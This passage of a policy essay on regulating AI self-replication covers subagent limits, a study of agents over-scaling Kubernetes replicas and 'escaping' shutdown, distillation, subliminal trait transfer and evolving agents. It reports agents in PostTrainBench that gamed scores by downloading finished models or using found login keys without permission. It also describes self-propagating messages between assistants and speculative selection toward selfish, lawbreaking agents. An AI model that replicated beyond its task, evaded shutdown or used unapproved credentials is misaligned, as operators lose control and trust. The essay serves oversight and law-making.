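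It also matters who decides whether a stopped model may continue. OpenAI's monitor alerts the user, who can tell the model to continue. That makes sense for false alarms, since the user knows the task best, but the user also most wants the job finished. After a serious alert, such as when a model tries to reach machines outside its task, someone else should decide whether to restart it.

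## How many subagents may an agent start?

An agent that stops on time may have started other agents to help it, and those may have started more. Coding and research products now routinely use subagents, so a ban on self-replication that covered every subagent would also ban those products. Whether a subagent should count as a copy depends mostly on what the first agent hands over to it and who can still stop it.

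### How an agent hands out work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such product. Suppose a user asks for the names of all board members of information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off its context after 200,000 tokens. It then writes instructions for several subagents, usually three to five at a time. Each subagent uses its own context and tools to search for part of the answer, then sends back its findings. The lead agent combines them and decides whether to start more subagents, and a final agent adds the citations. The multi-agent system answered this question correctly, while a single agent searching step by step failed.

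The lead agent has to give its subagents precise instructions. At first it sometimes gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic responded by adding rules of thumb to the lead agent's prompt: one agent for finding a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. These rules are advice that the model could still ignore.

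The multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used four times as many. It did 90.2 per cent better than the single agent on Anthropic's internal test, though some of that gain probably came from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work well.

The lead agent in that test was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4, a model with different weights. A ban on an agent copying "itself" would arguably not have applied, however many subagents the lead agent started.

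### What current products allow

Most products now set default limits on delegation depth (how many levels of subagents lie below the first agent) and on how many subagents can run at once. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the figures for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Subagents* gives those for its coding agent Codex, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives those for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Claude Code also has "workflows", in which Claude writes a script that starts the agents. The guide *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* gives the limits for those.

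| Product | Levels of subagents | Running at once | Total over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session | No limit |
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 | None listed |
| OpenClaw, September 2026 | 5 | 5 per agent, plus a limit of 8 | None listed |
| Claude Code workflows | Not given | 16 per run | 1,000 per run |

These numbers change quickly. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, Claude Code's subagents could not start subagents until an update on 9 June 2026 allowed five levels of nesting. By November the default was three.

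Claude Code doesn't enforce its limit of 20 when the "ultracode" setting is on, which has Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task. Resuming a finished subagent also skips the check, and a user can raise the limit to any whole number. OpenAI advises users to keep Codex at one level of delegation because with more levels, subagents can repeatedly start more subagents, which uses more tokens, time and computing power. Both companies seem to have designed these limits to prevent waste and accidents rather than to stop an agent that is trying to spread. Such an agent might get around them if it could edit its own settings.

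Hosting companies may impose almost no limit. Cloudflare's *Limits* allows "tens of millions+" of agents to run at once on one account, although Cloudflare uses "agent" to mean a small hosted program that doesn't have to use a language model.

### Counting the agents

If every agent starts *b* subagents and there are *d* levels below the first agent, the total is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ

If each agent starts 5 subagents, down to a depth of 3, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents in total. A depth of 4 gives 781.

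| Levels | Fan-out 2 | Fan-out 5 | Fan-out 10 | Fan-out 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 7 | 31 | 111 | 421 |
| 3 | 15 | 156 | 1,111 | 8,421 |
| 4 | 31 | 781 | 11,111 | 168,421 |
| 5 | 63 | 3,906 | 111,111 | 3,368,421 |

OpenClaw's defaults of five levels and five active subagents per agent allow a tree of 3,906 agents, including the first. Whether they could all run at once depends on the further limit of eight, which OpenClaw has described in two ways. In one version of its instructions, the limit is global, so only eight subagents can run at once across the whole program. In another, the limit applies separately to each agent that starts subagents. The whole tree could then run at once, because no agent may have more than five active subagents and so none would reach the limit of eight.

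The table assumes that each agent starts a fixed number of subagents over its lifetime. A depth limit alone doesn't ensure this. An agent limited to one level can start a subagent, wait for it to finish, start another, and continue for months. The early research system that started 50 subagents for a simple question would have obeyed a depth limit of one, because only the lead agent started them.

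A limit on concurrent agents also leaves the total uncapped. If Claude Code keeps 20 subagents running and each takes five minutes, a session can run 240 subagents an hour, or 5,760 a day, without exceeding either of its limits. That may be reasonable for a large job, but it would be misleading to describe the session as limited to 20 agents.

A cumulative limit bounds the total as long as the count doesn't reset with each new job. The limit of 1,000 agents applies to one workflow run, but Anthropic says that with ultracode on, a single request can turn into several workflows in a row.

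A token budget indirectly limits the total number of subagents, because every agent uses some tokens. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example in which all of Codex's subagents share 100,000 tokens, and the lead agent has to stop when the tokens run out. If each subagent needs at least 5,000 tokens to read its instructions and reply, the budget covers at most 20 subagents, regardless of how many levels they form. However, the budget doesn't restrict what those subagents may do, and starting a server takes very few tokens.

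### When delegation keeps growing

Real agents don't all start the same number of subagents. Mathematicians use a model called a branching process for populations like this, in which each member produces a random number of others. Let *m* be the average number of subagents that an agent starts over its life. The first agent starts *m* on average, those start *m*² between them, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the terms shrink and the expected total is

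1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

The expected total is 5 agents at *m* = 0.8, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99, so a small change to a prompt can change the total a great deal when *m* is close to 1. Above 1, the number of agents can keep growing until the money or the machines run out.

The average can mislead an operator. Suppose each agent has a 40 per cent chance of starting two subagents and otherwise starts none, so that *m* is 0.8. The first agent works alone in 60 per cent of jobs, but occasional jobs with dozens of agents raise the average to five agents per job. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, *m* becomes 1.2, and one job in three keeps growing unless someone stops it, while the rest still end on their own. An operator who tried this system three times would have about a 30 per cent chance of seeing all three jobs end normally, and could then wrongly conclude that it was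 safe.

A depth limit helps here. With *m* at 1.2 and a limit of three levels, the expected total is only 5.4 agents. But *m* includes every subagent an agent starts while it runs, and an agent can start many more in a month than in an hour. Longer-running agents may therefore need tighter limits even if they don't delegate more often.

Operators could estimate *m* from their logs, but they would have to count only the agents that were free to delegate. In the tree of 156, there were 31 such agents, and they started five subagents each. The depth limit stopped the 125 agents at the bottom from starting any, so including them would lower the average to just under 1 and make the tree look safe.

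### Do agents make more copies than they need?

Zhang and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested whether agents with permission to scale a service would scale it too far. They gave each agent control of a service on a Kubernetes cluster and told it that it was running as part of that service, but never mentioned copying. The laboratory's July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, had already explained the reason for this design. The researchers regard an agent's decision to replicate without being told to as the direct source of the risk.

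In the first scenario, requests piled up and the agent had to restore the service to a healthy state. In the second, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process repeatedly removed replicas. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 model configurations ten times in each scenario. They tested three models both with and without a reasoning step. Their main measure, the overuse rate, is the share of trials in which the agent created more replicas than the task required.

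| Model | Overuse under rising load | Overuse as replicas disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 80% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

A model's ability to replicate was a poor predictor of whether it would replicate too much. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added replicas in every trial of the first scenario, but Claude added exactly two each time, while Qwen added an average of 6.6. Reasoning seemed to help the Qwen3 models. When two replicas failed to reduce the load, the smaller model with reasoning checked whether the new replica was working yet, whereas without reasoning it tended to add more immediately.

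Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Whether that is true depends on what counts as pronounced. If overuse in two of ten trials is enough, 11 of the 21 configurations qualify in each scenario. If the standard is overuse in at least half the trials, seven qualify in one scenario and eight in the other, but 14 qualify in at least one scenario.

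"Uncontrolled" seems too strong for the first scenario. The task required three replicas, but the instructions didn't include that number, and an engineer might well add a fourth as a margin. Even the worst model averaged fewer than seven new replicas per trial. An ordinary autoscaler also adds replicas without a specific instruction each time, but its operator sets a maximum, and a maximum of three would have prevented any surplus here.

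The second scenario is harder to interpret because the researchers counted creating a new, separate deployment as success, describing it as an "escape" from the one being shut down. An agent that did this was arguably following its instructions, which were to keep the service available despite the reductions. Qwen 2.5 72B has a clean record in this scenario partly because it never managed to escape. It kept adding replicas to the shrinking deployment instead.

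The researchers also repeated the first scenario with an instruction not to use or interfere with any cluster resources. o4-mini then replicated in 20 per cent of trials, down from 90, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating. Qwen3 32B, without reasoning, still replicated in 90 per cent. The researchers write that all the Claude models stopped, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 adding replicas in every trial, as before. When they added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini replicated in 30 per cent of trials instead of 20. They see this as a sign that survival pressure can override a restriction, but the difference is one trial out of ten.

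The paper defines a second measure both as the total number of surplus replicas and as the total number of new replicas. In the first scenario, the total evidently includes every new replica, because Claude Sonnet 4 scores 20 with no overuse. In the second scenario, it can't include every new replica, because Qwen 2.5 72B scores zero despite replicating in eight trials. The paper's comparison of totals between scenarios is therefore unreliable.

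Some of the behaviour came from confusion. GPT-4o once tried to scale a deployment that didn't exist, and Qwen3 8B scaled someone else's service because it came first alphabetically. The replicas of closed models such as Claude contained only the agent's software and settings, and still relied on the developer's service to run the model. They would not meet the Fudan group's definition of self-replication, or the one at the start of Zhang and colleagues' paper, which includes copying the weights. The newest models in the study date from mid-2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The test's design should stay useful longer than its results, because it measures how many copies an agent makes when making some is part of its job.

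### Is a subagent a copy?

A subagent is in one sense a copy of the agent that started it. By default, a custom subagent in Claude Code runs on the same model as that agent, so starting one adds another instance of the model. But starting an instance need not load another copy of the weights, and the two agents usually differ in other ways. The subagent doesn't see the earlier conversation, and it has a smaller task and often fewer tools. Claude Code doesn't let it ask the user questions or use the tool that lets the main agent schedule itself to resume later.

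A "fork" is a kind of subagent that is much closer to a copy. It starts with the whole conversation so far and has the same instructions, model and tools as the agent that started it. Claude can start one without a request from the user. A ban based on how similar two agents are would apply to forks first, yet forks are among the least worrying examples because they run inside the same session, report back when they finish and can't start other forks.

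Similarity is therefore a poor test, and it would be better to ask what happens to the subagents when the operator stops the first agent. In OpenClaw, cancelling an agent also cancels everything below it, and if some subagents fail to stop when a user resets the conversation, the program reports the failure. The operator must be able to stop a subagent, because the agent that started it may not be able to. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, for example, the lead agent waited for its subagents and couldn't redirect them while they worked.

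Starting a subagent becomes replication when the new agent would keep running after the operator stopped the first one and could start further agents. Both conditions are necessary. An agent that keeps running but can't start others is a persistence problem, and one copy is easier to find than many. If the new agent can start others but stops when the first one does, it is still part of a single job, which a limit on the total number of agents can contain.

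Suppose an agent rents a server, installs an open-weight model there and gives it a login, a broad goal and permission to start more agents. If the new agent doesn't depend on the first one, this is replication, even if the new agent uses different weights and has slightly fewer permissions. If the same agent starts 500 subagents to update 500 files, and all of them stop when it stops, that is delegation. An inspector could test this by stopping the main agent and checking whether anything is still running a few minutes later.

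An operator might want an independent agent, such as a customer service agent that a coding agent has built and put online. That agent should need its own permission and its own named supervisor, because stopping the coding agent would no longer stop it.

### A number in the law, or limits that pass down?

A law forbidding an agent to start more than, say, 20 subagents would be easy to understand, and an inspector could check compliance by counting. But it would prohibit one of Anthropic's own example workflows, a change to 500 files, while permitting 20 agents that could each rent a server. It would also date quickly. Claude Code's default depth changed at least twice in 2026, and a legislature can't amend a statute that often.

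The alternative is to require that subagents inherit the limits of the agent that started them, which avoids having to decide how many subagents are too many. Under this rule, if a lead agent can't reach the internet, its subagents can't either. Codex already passes on its sandbox policy, which determines what an agent can reach on the computer, and OpenClaw passes on rules about tools.

Subagents inherit weak limits as well as strong ones. If a user has switched off permission prompts in the main Claude Code conversation, every subagent runs without them too, even if its own settings require stricter checks. A subagent can also have more access than the main agent, because a user can connect it to outside services that the main conversation can't use. This keeps the main agent's context tidy, but it also lets the main agent do through its subagent what it can't do directly. A law could allow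 this only where a person has set up the extra access, and prohibit an agent from granting a subagent more access than it has itself.

Every subagent can inherit the same permissions, but the original agent and all the subagents below it should share one budget and one limit on the number of subagents, just as they would share limits on copying if the agent had permission to copy itself.

Inherited limits are the better basis for a law, but they need to include a cap on the number of agents, because many agents that are each harmless can still overwhelm a computer or a supervisor together. The operator could set the cap for each job, counting agents at every level and those that have already finished. The law could require a person to approve any increase. For the 500 files, an operator might allow 600 agents, which leaves room to restart some that fail. If the lead agent requested a 601st,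 a person would have to find out why before approving it.

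## Does training a successor count as copying?

An agent that has used up its allowance of subagents could train a new model instead. If the law defined self-replication as copying weights, training the new model would not count, because its weights would differ. Yet the new model might do the old one's work and keep running after someone switched the old one off. Functional replication means producing a system that does what the original does without copying its weights.

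A system could create a successor by training another model on its own outputs, or by fine-tuning an open-weight model until it behaved like the original system. It could also give its instructions and memory to an existing model without training it.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

Suppose an engineer wants a small, cheap model that sorts invoices. She has a large model label 50,000 invoices and discards the labels that are obviously wrong. She then trains a small open-weight model on the remaining invoices, adjusting its weights a little each time to make the large model's label more probable. She needs only the large model's labels for this, not its weights. Finally, she tests the small model on invoices it has not seen.

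The student can learn more if it also sees how probable the teacher considered each answer. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 per cent and everything else 2 per cent. A student that sees only the teacher's answer learns "Canberra". A student that sees the probabilities also learns that Sydney is the likeliest mistake. A common measure of the gap between the teacher's probabilities *p* and the student's *q* is the sum, over all the options, of

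*p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

If the student starts with probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the gap is about 0.37. Training pushes the gap towards zero, which it reaches only when the two sets of probabilities match. Customers of a paid service often get only text, but an agent that could run its own weights could also supply the probabilities.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection", because the student learns to match the teacher only on what the engineer chose to measure. The student can match the teacher's test score but be worse at recognising when it doesn't know something, coping with hostile inputs, or telling which requests to refuse. Wang cites a study of distilled programming models in which researchers found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62 per cent that accuracy scores did not show. *Uncertainty Quantification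 for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a method for estimating the teacher's reliability will tend to be too optimistic about a weaker student, which fails in situations the teacher could handle. Students can also inherit unwanted things, such as private data that the teacher had memorised.

A court that looked for an exact copy would never find one in a distilled model. But a distilled model that kept its teacher's programming skill and no longer refused harmful requests could be more dangerous than an exact copy.

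### The distillation of Claude, according to Anthropic

Anthropic has accused its competitors of the largest reported cases of distillation between companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it claims that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of which went to MiniMax. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

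By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba allegedly used some 3,500 accounts, averaging about 43,000 exchanges each. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Alibaba of recording Claude's reasoning as well as its answers, and using both to fine-tune three versions of Qwen. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data taken by around 90 to 99 per cent.

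These figures all come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) offers some outside support, reporting that the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies by name in a September alert of systematically mining American models since 2024. But the number of exchanges does not show how much of Qwen's ability came from Claude, or how closely the two models now resemble each other.

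If Anthropic is right, its competitors reproduced some of Claude's abilities without moving any of its weights, so a ban on copying weights would not apply. But it would be odd to call this *self*-replication, because Claude answered questions and people at other companies decided to train on the answers. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method, which leading laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

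### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A student model can also acquire traits that don't appear in its training data. Cloud and co-authors reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their work the next year.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell the teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train the student model on the rest, without mentioning cats. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it has often become more likely to answer "cat".

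Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in a Qwen model. It did not appear when the teacher and student started training from different random weights. That suggested hidden traits could pass only between models that shared a base.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short mathematical explanation. An invented model with two weights can illustrate it. Suppose the base model's weights are (0, 0), and giving the teacher a love of cats changes its weights to (1, 0). The student also starts at (0, 0), and training on the teacher's numbers moves it to (0.2, 0.3). Its squared distance from the teacher falls from 1 to 0.8² + 0.3², or 0.73. The first weight, which carries the love of cats, has risen to 0.2 even though the data had nothing to do with cats.

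In general, if the teacher moved a distance ε in a direction Δ (of length one) and the student moves by δ, the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

|δ|² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

A small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher whenever it goes even partly in the teacher's direction. This explanation depends on the two models sharing a starting point, because the same weight in an unrelated model might have nothing to do with cats.

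Later work has weakened the conclusion about a shared base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The control students had learned from numbers without the hidden preference. The last column of the table gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal, across only the trials where the student beat every control.

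| Teacher and student | Trials that beat every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Hidden traits can pass between unrelated models, but much less often and more weakly than between related ones, at least when students learned from numbers. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general use of language got worse. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage.

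In some models the signal was surprisingly simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, matching only how often the teacher had used each number. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In one of their tests, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers, up from 9 per cent, but only when it had the same standing instructions as in training. With no instructions, the figure was 13 per cent. The effect also disappeared when they retrained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect with full retraining, in a small Pythia model. The traits in both projects were mostly preferences for particular animals, so neither shows that commercial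 distillation would pass on anything dangerous.

Ordinary text may carry traits from teacher to student better than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which data meant to teach concise answers passed biases from one family of models to another. None of the defences the researchers tried reliably detected the biases in the data. The student may also inherit a trait inexactly. In tests with 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found strong transfer between similar traits, so a student could end up favouring a colour close to its teacher's favourite.

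An inspector therefore can't clear a successor just by reading its training data. It would help more to know which model produced the data and which base model the successor started from.

### Can agents train models by themselves?

The companies that Anthropic accuses have large research staffs. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can do some of a research staff's work alone. The work is post-training, which turns a base model, which can only continue a text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one GPU. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* results page, the agent chooses its own data and method, and no human may interact with it.

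The final score combines seven tests and four base models, each with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. In March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2 per cent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results from November, including some for its own scaffold, which lets several agents draw on a library of over 300 research papers.

| Who did the post-training | Overall score | Using software tools | Open-ended requests |
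|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 19.0 | 23.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 27.2 | 56.1 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 | 94.4 | 26.4 |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 92.0 | 34.7 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 | 85.0 | 70.2 |

The best agents now beat the developers at training small models to use software tools, but remain far behind on open-ended requests. The comparison slightly favors the agents, because they could train for one test at a time while the developers had to make a general assistant. None of the agents made anything like a copy of itself, since the models they trained were far smaller than the agents' own models. Still, an agent would need to be able to train other models to make a successor, and OpenAI's models nearly doubled their score over three versions. Researchers are also trying to teach models this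 skill directly, as in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026).

Some agents cheated, either by downloading a finished model instead of training one or by using login keys they found for paid AI services, without permission, to generate training data. Training on that data is distillation from a teacher model that nobody approved, and the agent itself decided to do it. The agent was presumably trying to get a higher score, not to create a successor, but the same behaviour in a company could leave behind a model of unknown origin.

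### Passing on instructions and memory

An agent that gives its instructions and memory to another model doesn't need to train anything. The November results suggest that this swap can cost little. In Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 scored 32.9 on PostTrainBench. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.0 in the same scaffold, and GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, scored 31.7. Moving GLM-5.2 to the TrainExplorer scaffold then raised its score to 39.0. On this test, changing the scaffold made more difference than changing the model. (The averages hide some large differences. Kimi K3 scored only 9.7 on tool use, where the other two scored about 47.)

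Text can also spread between AI systems without any transfer of model weights. Since 2024, Cohen, Bitton, Nassi and other researchers have shown in tests that a message can cause an AI assistant to repeat it in messages to other assistants, which may run on different models.

A self-propagating message of this kind is more like a chain letter than an AI system, because all its abilities belong to the assistants that read it. Laws against computer misuse seem to fit it better than a ban on self-replication. The exception would be a text with enough instructions and memory to recreate a particular agent wherever it arrived.

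### When is a successor the same system?

A ban that covers functional replication needs a criterion for when a new system counts as a copy of an old one. Four candidates are equal abilities, similar behaviour, shared goals, and causal descent, meaning that the new system came from the old one's weights, outputs or memory.

Three cases are useful for comparing them. The first is the engineer's invoice model. The second is a laboratory's next-generation model, for which agents running on the previous model wrote most of the training code, produced much of the data and graded the answers, all on the staff's orders. The third is a shop's customer service agent after the owner switches to a different company's model but keeps the old instructions and two years of notes.

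| Criterion | Invoice model | Next-generation model | Shop's agent on a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal abilities | No | No, it is more capable | Depends on the new model |
| Similar behaviour | Only with invoices | Partly | Probably, in that job |
| Shared goals | Hard to say | Unknown | Yes, the ones the owner set |
| Causal descent | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the notes |

Equal abilities are a poor sign of copying. Rival companies often release models of about the same strength, and neither is a copy of the other. A test based on equal abilities would also exclude a next-generation model because it is more capable than its predecessor.

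Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of copying. If two unrelated models each answer 95 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, they must agree on at least 90 per cent of them. People can also miss real differences. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot sent about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, the customers were using a different model without knowing it, and a court that relied on their impressions would have wrongly concluded that it was Kimi.

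A test based on shared goals comes closest to capturing what people fear, which is that a system could allow its own shutdown because a successor would carry on its project. But nobody can reliably determine a model's goals. The goals that people assign are too common to show that one system is a copy of another, since thousands of shops want their agents to answer questions politely and sell shoes.

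One advantage of causal descent is that investigators can check it against training records. It applies to all three cases, but it is strongest in the least worrying one, the invoice model, whose training labels all came from its teacher. The next-generation model may get only part of its training data from its predecessor. Many new models also learn from web pages that contain older models' output, so without a threshold, causal descent would link almost all models.

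Descent is most useful for deciding which systems deserve a closer look. A regulator could then ask, as with subagents, whether the new system would keep running after the operator stopped the old one and whether it could start others. The invoice model can't start other systems, and the shop's agent stops when the owner closes the account. The next-generation model might well have both abilities if the laboratory gave it tools and access to servers, so it is the one that needs supervision.

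### "Similar or greater abilities"

The IDAIS Beijing statement partly avoids this problem by counting any new system an AI creates "of similar or greater abilities" as replication, unless humans both approve and assist. This includes a next-generation model that is better than its maker. But the new system doesn't have to resemble the old one or descend from it, so the definition could also cover much ordinary development.

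Suppose a law firm tells an agent to fine-tune a strong open-weight model overnight on the firm's old contracts. The agent creates a system with abilities similar to its own, mostly because the original model already had them. Because the firm approved the work but did not help with it, the agent has technically broken the rule, even though the result is just a better tool for drafting contracts.

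The phrase also leaves open which abilities count. A small model that matched its maker at using software tools and failed at everything else might or might not be "similar". And the requirement for assistance becomes harder to meet as laboratories automate. If agents do nearly all the work on the next model, a laboratory could break the rule by becoming more efficient, even with full approval from its staff. (The EU's recital 110 mentions models training other models too, but only as a risk, so it doesn't need such a precise boundary.)

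### Requiring initiative or intent

A narrower rule could cover only successors that an AI system makes on its own initiative, rather than a person's. It would allow the invoice model, the law firm's model and the shop's agent, and would leave the distillation of Claude to contract and trade secret law. It would still cover an agent that was told to reduce customer service costs and responded by training a model on its own answers and putting it online.

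A test based on who took the initiative is hard to apply because people and agents often share it. In PostTrainBench, researchers decided to have a new model trained, and the agent decided nearly everything else. An agent that used a login key it had found also chose a teacher that nobody had approved. The law would have to name the decisions that matter, such as making a new model, choosing another AI system as its teacher, and deploying the result. An agent would have taken the initiative if it made one of these decisions without an instruction that covered it. The rule would then be very close to requiring express permission.

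Initiative can't be a condition of every offence either, since a criminal could simply order the successors.

A rule that required intent would be narrower still, covering only a system that makes a successor in order to continue its own existence or aims. It would exempt an agent that trains a model on its own answers because they are the cheapest data available. But an agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted because, as Wang notes, such explanations need not reveal how a model reached its decision. The subliminal experiments also show that a student can inherit a trait without any sign that the teacher was trying to pass it on, so an intent rule would not cover a successor that inherited something dangerous by accident.

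Requiring records would be more practical. For each new model, an operator could record the base model, the teacher models, any memory the new model received and the person who approved its use. The engineer could do this for her invoice model in a few minutes. An agent that secretly trained a successor would either omit or falsify the record, and an investigator could prove either without knowing the agent's goal.

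## Should the ban target only copies that vary and compete?

Copies that differ from one another can be harder to control than identical ones. A copy that happened to be harder to find would outlast the rest, and if its own copies inherited the trait, hard-to-find copies would become more common without anyone designing them. A ban could therefore apply only to AI systems that evolve in this way and allow exact copying.

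### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out what a population needs to evolve by natural selection. Its members must differ from one another, offspring must tend to inherit those differences from their parents, and some of the differences must lead to more surviving offspring. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to software too.

The hypothetical company's 100 replicas fail the first condition because they all load the same file. Copying errors could in theory introduce differences. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate for DNA of at most about one in ten billion letters per generation, after repair. At that rate, a 14-gigabyte file of weights would pick up about eleven wrong bits each time it was copied. But a computer can compare the copy's digital fingerprint with the original's and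 reject a copy with even one error. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), which proposes deliberately adding mutation to AI models, also notes that modern AI systems don't naturally have heritable variation.

Agents that rewrite their own instructions are different. Suppose 1,000 agents handle refund requests, and each can edit its notes and pass them to any agent it starts. One agent writes that jobs go faster when it splits them and gives the pieces to new agents. It then starts more agents than the others do and gives each of them the note. The note meets all three conditions, even though the weights never change and no agent is trying to spread. It becomes more common because agents that follow it start more agents.

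Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to an existing research system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, subagents, skills and memory during a single run. This would become evolution only if several such agents passed on their changes and some passed them on more often than others, because one agent that improves itself isn't a population.

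*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls the inheritance of learned improvements "Lamarckian", after the naturalist who thought animals passed on traits they had acquired during their lives. It distinguishes this from Darwinian selection among existing variants, and from evolution in which agents decide where to search for improvements. The refund agents combine Lamarckian inheritance with Darwinian selection, since they write the notes themselves and the notes then spread at different rates.

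### How fast can a variant take over?

Suppose one copy in 1,000 has a change that gives it 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the others. The ratio of changed to unchanged copies starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The changed copies make up half the population when

1.1ⁿ = 999, so *n* = ln 999 / ln 1.1 ≈ 72.5

Reaching half takes 73 generations, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes another 73. With an advantage of only 1 per cent, reaching half would take 695 generations.

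The calculation works whether or not the population is growing. If an operator kept the refund service at exactly 1,000 agents, the note would still take over, so limiting the number of copies doesn't prevent evolution. But a change that begins in a single copy can die out by chance. If the number of descendants varies randomly around an average of 1.1 (following a Poisson distribution), this happens about 82 per cent of the time.

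For software, a generation is the time between starting a copy and starting the copies made from it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) suggests that future AI systems could copy and modify their code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. The table shows how much generation length matters.

| What counts as a generation | Length | Time for 73 generations |
|---|---|---|
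| A developer releases a new model | 4 months | 24 years |
| Agents start each morning with notes from the day before | 1 day | 10 weeks |
| A model copies itself to another server, at the pace of the Palisade chain | 54 minutes | 2.7 days |
| A program modifies and copies itself 1,000 times an hour | 3.6 seconds | 4.4 minutes |

The last row is speculative. Copying a page of notes takes almost no time, but loading a large model takes minutes. An advantage also takes time to have an effect. For example, if a change helps agents finish week-long jobs, and operators start more of the agents that finish first, selection can't work much faster than one generation a week, however quickly the agents copy themselves.

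### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks, of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, thinks natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies will adopt whatever helps them beat their rivals and will gradually give up oversight to save time and money. He also thinks natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

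For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies copy it, and lawbreaking agents spread without anyone intending it.

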